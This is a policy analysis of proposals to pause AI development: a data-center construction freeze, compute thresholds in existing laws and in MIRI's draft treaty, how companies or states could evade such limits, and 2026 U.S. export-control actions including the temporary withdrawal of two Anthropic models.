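Nat Purser, a policy advocate at the nonprofit Public Knowledge, writes in Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* that the bill is a "double-bank shot" because it regulates buildings to limit compute, and limits compute to limit capability. Purser argues that controls on nuclear weapons have worked fairly well because the weapons need rare materials, whereas a data center needs only land, electricity, cooling, fiber and chips. Of these, only chips are easy to control. AI made up only a quarter of data center work in 2025, so the freeze would also affect much other work.

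The evidence supports Purser on the first link more than on the second. A building freeze is an unreliable way to limit compute, since companies can build elsewhere and upgrade what they have. But if Whitfill and colleagues are right, limiting compute greatly limits capability. That makes a case for limiting compute more directly. Purser partly supports this approach, recommending aggressive controls on chip exports without the bill's other conditions. Purser also recommends that Congress protect whistleblowers and fund a safety institute with the power to test advanced models.

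Depp, who writes from a free-market position, makes the related objection that blocking a data center does not remove the demand it would have served. This is a strong argument about electricity bills in one state, but a weaker one against someone who wants to slow AI, because that person hopes demand will go unmet. A nationwide freeze would leave some demand unmet, at least for a while.

Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) argues that local halts give communities time but will not slow the national momentum behind projects already under way. It recommends disclosure rules and protection for electricity customers. Those measures would help neighbors but would not slow AI either. They are also compatible with a halt, since New York's order combines a halt with a study of the same problems.

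Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* objects from the left that a moratorium would concentrate wealth further. This is plausible, because a freeze would make existing data centers scarcer and more valuable, and the largest technology companies own many of them. By May 2026, the hourly price of renting AI chips had already risen about 30% that year, according to Epoch AI. A tax on those gains could offset this effect, but the bill doesn't include one.

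### Would it make AI safety a partisan cause?

Purser also fears that a freeze led by progressives could make AI safety a left-wing issue just when it needs support from both parties. Some supporters of an international treaty against superintelligence share this worry. Much of the public anger at data centers is about water and electricity, and these supporters think a law that relies on that anger would make later safety laws look like environmental politics.

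Opposition to data centers is not especially partisan, however. In a July 2026 Quinnipiac poll that Depp cites, 74% of Pennsylvania voters opposed an AI data center in their community, and Republicans, Democrats and independents agreed. In August Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, ordered regulators to freeze grid approvals for data centers until the state finished an audit. But these objections are to local effects, so Republicans who oppose a data center nearby may still reject a law meant to slow AI, especially one that also requires union labor.

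A reader who replied to Purser's article saw the mixture as an advantage, because people who come to the issue over their power bills may take AI risk more seriously when they hear about it from allies. Both effects are plausible, but nobody seems to have tested either with voters or legislators.

### Would the United States lose ground to China?

David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, described the bill as "stopping progress completely so China wins the AI race", according to *The AI Infrastructure Clash*. Senator John Fetterman, a Democrat, agreed that a pause would wave a "surrender flag". The best version of this argument is about the size of the American lead. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leading country that stops and a rival six months behind. The rival gets about 81% of its early progress by learning from the leader, so it slows down as the gap closes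 and takes 12 months to catch up. Gan took the 12-month figure from the AI Futures Project and fitted the model to it, so the figure is a judgment rather than a finding.

Sacks's description does not fit a building freeze, because American companies would keep doing research on the largest stock of compute in the world. China is still far behind in hardware. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. The federal bill's ban on chip exports would also slow China's purchases.

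The lead would still shrink over time, because a US freeze would narrow the gap in compute. In Gan's model, a rival that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Purser adds that long-lasting export controls push other countries to make their own chips. A freeze of about a year is therefore much easier to defend against this objection than one that lasts until Congress agrees on jobs, electricity prices and AI safety.

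Alex Pfeiffer, a former Trump White House official, uses the history of nuclear power to warn against a long halt. In *We’ve seen the data center hysterics before* (Washington Examiner, 2026), he argues that America stopped building reactors, lost the suppliers and skilled workers it needed, and then struggled to finish the Vogtle plant in Georgia, while China now has 61 reactors running and 39 under construction. He blames opponents of nuclear power, although utilities stopped ordering reactors mainly for economic reasons. His point about lost skills holds whatever the cause, but it applies much more to a halt of decades than to one of a year or two, after which most builders and suppliers would still be in business.

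## What would a pause defined by computing power need in order to hold?

A freeze on buildings limits compute only loosely, so some people who want to slow AI propose limiting compute itself. That requires a specific threshold, a way to tell whether anyone has exceeded it, and inspectors with enough access to check.

### What to count

Regulators could count the operations used to train a model, a rough guide to how capable it will be, but only the developer knows that total first-hand. They could instead count the chips an owner has connected together, which an inspector can check by visiting the building. Or they could count chips as makers sell them, which involves few companies but doesn't show how buyers use the chips.

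A serious pause would need counts of the operations each developer runs, the chips it has, and the chips sold to it. A developer can't misreport its operations by much if inspectors know how many chips it has, and they will know that only if sellers report who bought them.

### The thresholds already in law

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, counting both the original training and later fine-tuning. Developers above that threshold must publish a report when they release a model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. Those with more than $500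 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same threshold and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

None of these laws forbids a training run of any size. Crossing 10²⁶ FLOP in California triggers paperwork requirements, and each violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million. By comparison, the 36,000 H100 chips that could do that much work in 100 days would cost more than $1 billion at 2025 prices. The European Commission can order a company to withdraw a model, but it would do so because of the model's risks, not because the developer had passed 10²⁵ FLOP.

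Officials use the computing threshold in these laws to decide which companies to watch, so a badly chosen threshold does limited harm. A ban would stop harmless work if its threshold were too low and allow a dangerous model if it were too high.

### A draft treaty with a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, thinks catastrophe is the most likely result if anyone builds superintelligence with current methods. In November 2025 its staff published a draft treaty to prevent that, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which MIRI later condensed in its *Summary* (2026). Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans every training run above 10²⁴ FLOP.

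Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need advance approval. The developer's government would send the training code, the data and an estimate of the FLOP to a new international technical body. American and Chinese inspectors, both present at the site, would have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only techniques on an approved list. The technical body could ask for copies of the partly trained model and pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. Anyone could do a run below 10²² FLOP without approval.

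The last column of this table gives the time a 50 MW data center full of H100s would take to reach each number if the chips ran at a third of their top speed.

| Rule | What it counts | Threshold (FLOP) | What happens above it | Time at 50 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York laws | Training of one model | 10²⁶ | Reports and published safety plans | 100 days |
| EU AI Act | Training of one model | 10²⁵ | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports | 10 days |
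| MIRI draft | One training run | 10²⁴ | Ban | 23 hours |
| MIRI draft | Further training of a model that predates the treaty | 10²³ | Ban | 2.3 hours |
| MIRI draft | One training run | 10²² | Approval and inspection | 14 minutes |

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. They instead propose a training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, which is low enough to leave a margin for error. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, GPT-4 probably took about twenty times the limit, and between 50 and 100 models had passed it by mid-2025. The treaty would therefore set new training back by several years while letting people keep using most existing models.

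The draft's commentary cites as a precedent the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. Seismographs can detect a large underground explosion from the other side of the world, but a training run sends out no such signal, so the draft relies on controlling the chips. Any linked set of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a site that its government had declared to the technical body. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these sets, and would need to give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Owners could keep their chips and use them to run existing models.

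The two limits fit together. Sixteen H100s running at full speed would take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴. A single rack of 72 Blackwell chips, which draws about 145 kilowatts, could reach 10²⁴ in roughly six months at a third of full speed. A power limit like the 20 MW threshold in the federal data center bill would miss that rack, which draws less than 1% of that amount.

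### Splitting a run across sites

Splitting a training run among ten buildings doesn't change the total FLOP, so the California and European laws would treat it like any other run. Splitting the run could get around a limit on clusters or megawatts, depending on what counts as one site. New York's data center order combines only adjoining buildings, while the U.S. Senate bill also combines "otherwise connected sites" under common ownership. The MIRI draft is the broadest, combining any chips that work together on a task, or whose machines exchange more than 25 gigabits a second, wherever they are.

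Splitting a run across sites slows it down, because the chips have to keep exchanging results and links between sites are much slower than links inside a building. Researchers have trained small models over ordinary internet connections by letting each site work alone for many steps before merging the results. A hundred sets of 16 H100s, each small enough to escape registration, would cost about $50 million and could in principle perform 10²⁴ FLOP in a week, though in practice slow links would make the run much longer. The draft also caps the memory of an unregistered set at 1,280 gigabytes, which makes it harder to train a large model this way. But inspectors can apply the test for whether chips are working together only to chips they have found.

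### Compute spent after the first training

Developers now train finished models further on tasks with checkable answers, which can improve them a great deal. SB 53 counts this training, and the MIRI draft also treats it as training, with a stricter limit of 10²³ FLOP for models that predate the treaty. Anyone can already download many of those models. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using them, and aim only to stop large modifications.

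The draft's limits apply to each run, so unless inspectors added up successive runs on the same model, a developer could do a hundred runs of just under 10²² FLOP without asking anyone. A developer could also get around the limit by having a powerful model write the examples a smaller one learns from, since writing them doesn't count as training. The draft addresses this indirectly, by requiring inspectors to check how developers produced the data for runs above 10²² FLOP.

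None of these thresholds counts the compute used to run a finished model. A model can often solve harder problems if it runs longer, so a company could get better results without new training. Scher and colleagues admit that this weakens their plan. They also warn that a halt would have to control how people use models, as well as how they train them, once a model exists that could cause a catastrophe just by running or could do much of the work of AI research. Inspectors would then need to know what customers were asking for, which is far more intrusive than counting chips. A compute cap is therefore much easier to enforce if it starts before anyone has built such a model.

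### A fixed number goes out of date

Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP four years from now would produce a model about as capable as one that takes 8 × 10²⁵ today. To hold capability steady, governments would have to cut the permitted cluster size by the same factor each year, and after two and a half years the limit would be a single H100. Soon after, they would have to monitor home computers.

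One commenter on MIRI's explanation of its thresholds thought it possible to build superintelligence with 10²⁰ FLOP, which one H100 can perform in about 27 hours. The commenter added that nobody could enforce a limit that low, so a plan should not depend on enforcing one.

The draft's solution is to restrict research that makes training more efficient. Scher and colleagues argue that a cap on compute alone would fail because better algorithms would make up for the missing chips. They point to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which by one estimate cut the computing needed about sevenfold in one step. They would enforce the restriction by interviewing researchers, protecting whistleblowers and gathering intelligence, which they think is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

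The ban on research is the hardest part of the plan to carry out. Inspectors can't observe ideas the way they can count chips, and a researcher can test many ideas on a few machines that no one has to register. The head count also assumes that people do the research. If AI systems do more of it, a government would have to monitor what those systems are working on too. In the United States, the ban would face a First Amendment challenge.

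Someone would also have to keep lowering the computing threshold. Under the draft, the head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China agreed to keep it. Either government could therefore let the limit go out of date by withholding its consent.

### Would AI compute leak less than mining?

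After China banned Bitcoin mining in 2021, miners moved their machines abroad, and some carried on in secret. Both should be harder with AI, because factories in Taiwan make most of the world's AI chips, so a few governments could track nearly all new ones from the start. Mining machines also come from a small number of makers, but China's ban applied only to mining and did not stop those makers from exporting.

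The largest AI sites are also hard to hide. Scher and colleagues expect that anyone looking could find a data center with more than 100,000 H100s from its size and power draw. They expect that intelligence agencies could probably find one with about 10,000 H100s, which would draw roughly 14 MW.

But a prohibited run needs far fewer chips than that. A hidden site with 5,000 H100s would draw about 7 MW, and at a third of full speed it would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in a week. Governments would have to find it through sales records, police work and informers. The site would cost more than $150 million at 2025 prices, so its owner would probably be a state or a rich company.

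Chips that companies have already bought make the search harder. If inspectors accounted for 99.9% of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, 20,000 would still be missing, and those chips could repeat GPT-4's training in about five weeks if someone gathered them in one place. Scher and colleagues therefore reject plans that would track only new chips. They note that checks built into the chips could replace inspectors' visits, but they rely on an estimate that a version able to resist a capable government would take two to five years.

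AI computing could also shift to places a pause doesn't cover more easily than mining could, because a company that can't buy chips in its own country can rent them in another.

### The November 2026 rule on renting chips

Until recently U.S. export controls allowed this. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers them, decided in 2009 that renting out computing power over a network was not an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, reports that the bureau reaffirmed this decision in 2014. A Chinese company that couldn't buy Nvidia's best chips could legally use them in Malaysia.

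A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, closed part of this gap. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around the limits on chip shipments. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, a seller now needs a license to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows that a data center will use them to provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a U.S. arms embargo. The requirement also applies if a data center's owner starts serving such customers after it has the chips.

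The rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores 15,824, so the limit is about 758 H100s, which would draw about 1 MW. The rule also adds up the capacity of data centers that companies have networked to work as one.

This would be a loose cap on training. At a third of full speed, 758 H100s would pass MIRI's proposed limit in about 46 days and match the computing power used to train DeepSeek-V3 in four and a half months. A company could also rent a similar number at several unconnected data centers.

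BIS has more leverage over the data centers than over their customers. Data centers that already provide this much compute to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a license or "face future export restrictions". An owner that ignored the rule would keep its existing chips but might be unable to buy newer ones, a serious threat in a business that replaces its equipment every few years. The rule also requires a license to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company. Data center demand moved to three of those countries, or may move there next, after Singapore began rationing.

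This rule applies to customers based on their nationality, regardless of what they compute. An American company may train a model of any size on the same chips, so the rule handicaps a rival without creating a pause. Enforcing a pause would require cloud companies to report what their largest customers were doing, whatever their country, and someone to check the reports.

Export controls can also loosen quickly. In January 2026, ten months before the rental rule, BIS made it easier for China to get chips of the H200 class, the H100's successor, by agreeing to consider license applications case by case (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). The rental rule is itself interim and open for comment until January 19, 2027. A treaty would commit governments more firmly than an agency rule does.

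### The government withdraws two models

In June 2026 the U.S. government stopped the use of two Anthropic AI models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, without restricting any building or limiting FLOP. Anthropic's earlier Mythos model had alarmed officials in April with its ability to hack computer systems.

Early that month President Trump had signed an executive order setting up a voluntary system for companies to give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release. The order ruled out any mandatory license, according to the free-market R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*. Then on June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get U.S. approval before letting foreign nationals use the two models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at that scale, so it shut off both models for everyone, according to Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules*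 (2026), which summarizes an article by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein.

The department relied on export control regulations, which treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. Lawfare, a national security law publication, called this the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

The order's legal basis was weak. A Harvard Law Review essay argued that the theory fits badly, because a model's answers do not exist until a user asks for them, and BIS has said that potential access to technology is not a release of it. BIS had also held for years that using software on someone else's server was generally not an export. It could have used the Biden administration's category of controlled goods for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but Trump's BIS had said in 2025 that it would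 not enforce that category. The November 2026 rule formally deleted the category. The government lifted the order before any court appears to have ruled on it, so it is not known whether the order would have survived.

The restrictions ended in two steps. On June 26 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards" were now in place for a list of trusted organizations to use Mythos 5, and he let Anthropic's foreign employees use it again, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. Four days later he lifted the remaining restrictions, as Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reported, and Anthropic restored the models on July 1. The order did not specify what would end it, so it lasted until Lutnick was satisfied.

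The order was much faster than any moratorium on buildings, taking two models away from the whole world in a day. But it only stopped people from using those models. It set no limit on training, so Anthropic could still build the next ones, though the order must have disrupted the work of the company's foreign researchers for two weeks. It also worked only because the models ran on servers that Anthropic controlled. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that a developer can't take back a model's weights after publishing them.

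The order also applied only to Anthropic. Just Security found no clear reason for singling out the company's models, and noted speculation about an earlier dispute. In February the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk after it refused to let the government use its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Whatever the real reason for the order, people are likely to suspect such a motive when the government can act without a published test. A compute threshold would treat every developer above it alike, which is one of the better arguments for using one.

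The government has since moved away from a numerical threshold. Its framework for reviewing models covers those that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", according to the Center for American Progress, which calls the system voluntary in name only. This test does not go out of date as training gets cheaper, but it rises with the best models, so it could never hold AI at a fixed level. Officials also still have to judge which models meet it. When *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reviewed the framework in October, the administration had still not published it, so it was unclear which models it covered.

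### What a state, a nation and a treaty could enforce

| Level | What it could check and stop | What would escape |
|---|---|---|
| A state | New sites, and the paperwork of developers that do business there | Training in other states, chip sales, rented compute abroad |
| The United States alone | Construction, large training runs at home, most chip exports, access to American models | Foreign developers with their own chips |
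| A treaty led by the United States and China | Chip clusters and training runs in every member country | Small or secret clusters, new algorithms, countries that stay out |

A state can require reports from a developer even if the developer trains its models elsewhere, as California does. But if a state banned large training runs, developers would run them in another state. The state would also have no record of chip sales to help it find hidden runs, and its ban would be the kind of AI law that federal officials most want to override.

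The federal government could require every cloud company and chip owner in the country to report large clusters and training runs, and could inspect them. Its control over exports also gives it influence abroad that no state has. But Scher and colleagues think that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Other countries have money to spend on AI too, and Purser's Asterisk article cites a projection that data center capacity in the Middle East will more than triple in five years, to 3.3 GW. Much of that capacity will run on American chips. Washington could withhold them, but that would work only as long as nobody else made good ones.

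The same paper estimates that an agreement between the United States and China that other countries ignored would last perhaps a couple of years before the next developer reached the frontier. Its draft agreement therefore includes export controls and sanctions against countries that stay out, and allows members to disrupt projects working toward superintelligence. The agreement would also end the American lead, expose company secrets to foreign inspectors and require governments to track AI researchers.

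Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse such powers, but argue that continuing on the present path is worse, because the first superintelligence could leave as few as one to ten people in control of it. That argument will persuade only people who expect superintelligence fairly soon, since others will see little benefit in the treaty to outweigh its drawbacks.

They also say the political will for a treaty doesn't yet exist, and suggest starting with transparency between governments and adding restrictions in stages. Some of the early steps would be useful even without a treaty. For example, a national register of large chip clusters would make it possible to enforce a later limit, and building one would take much longer than writing the limit into law.
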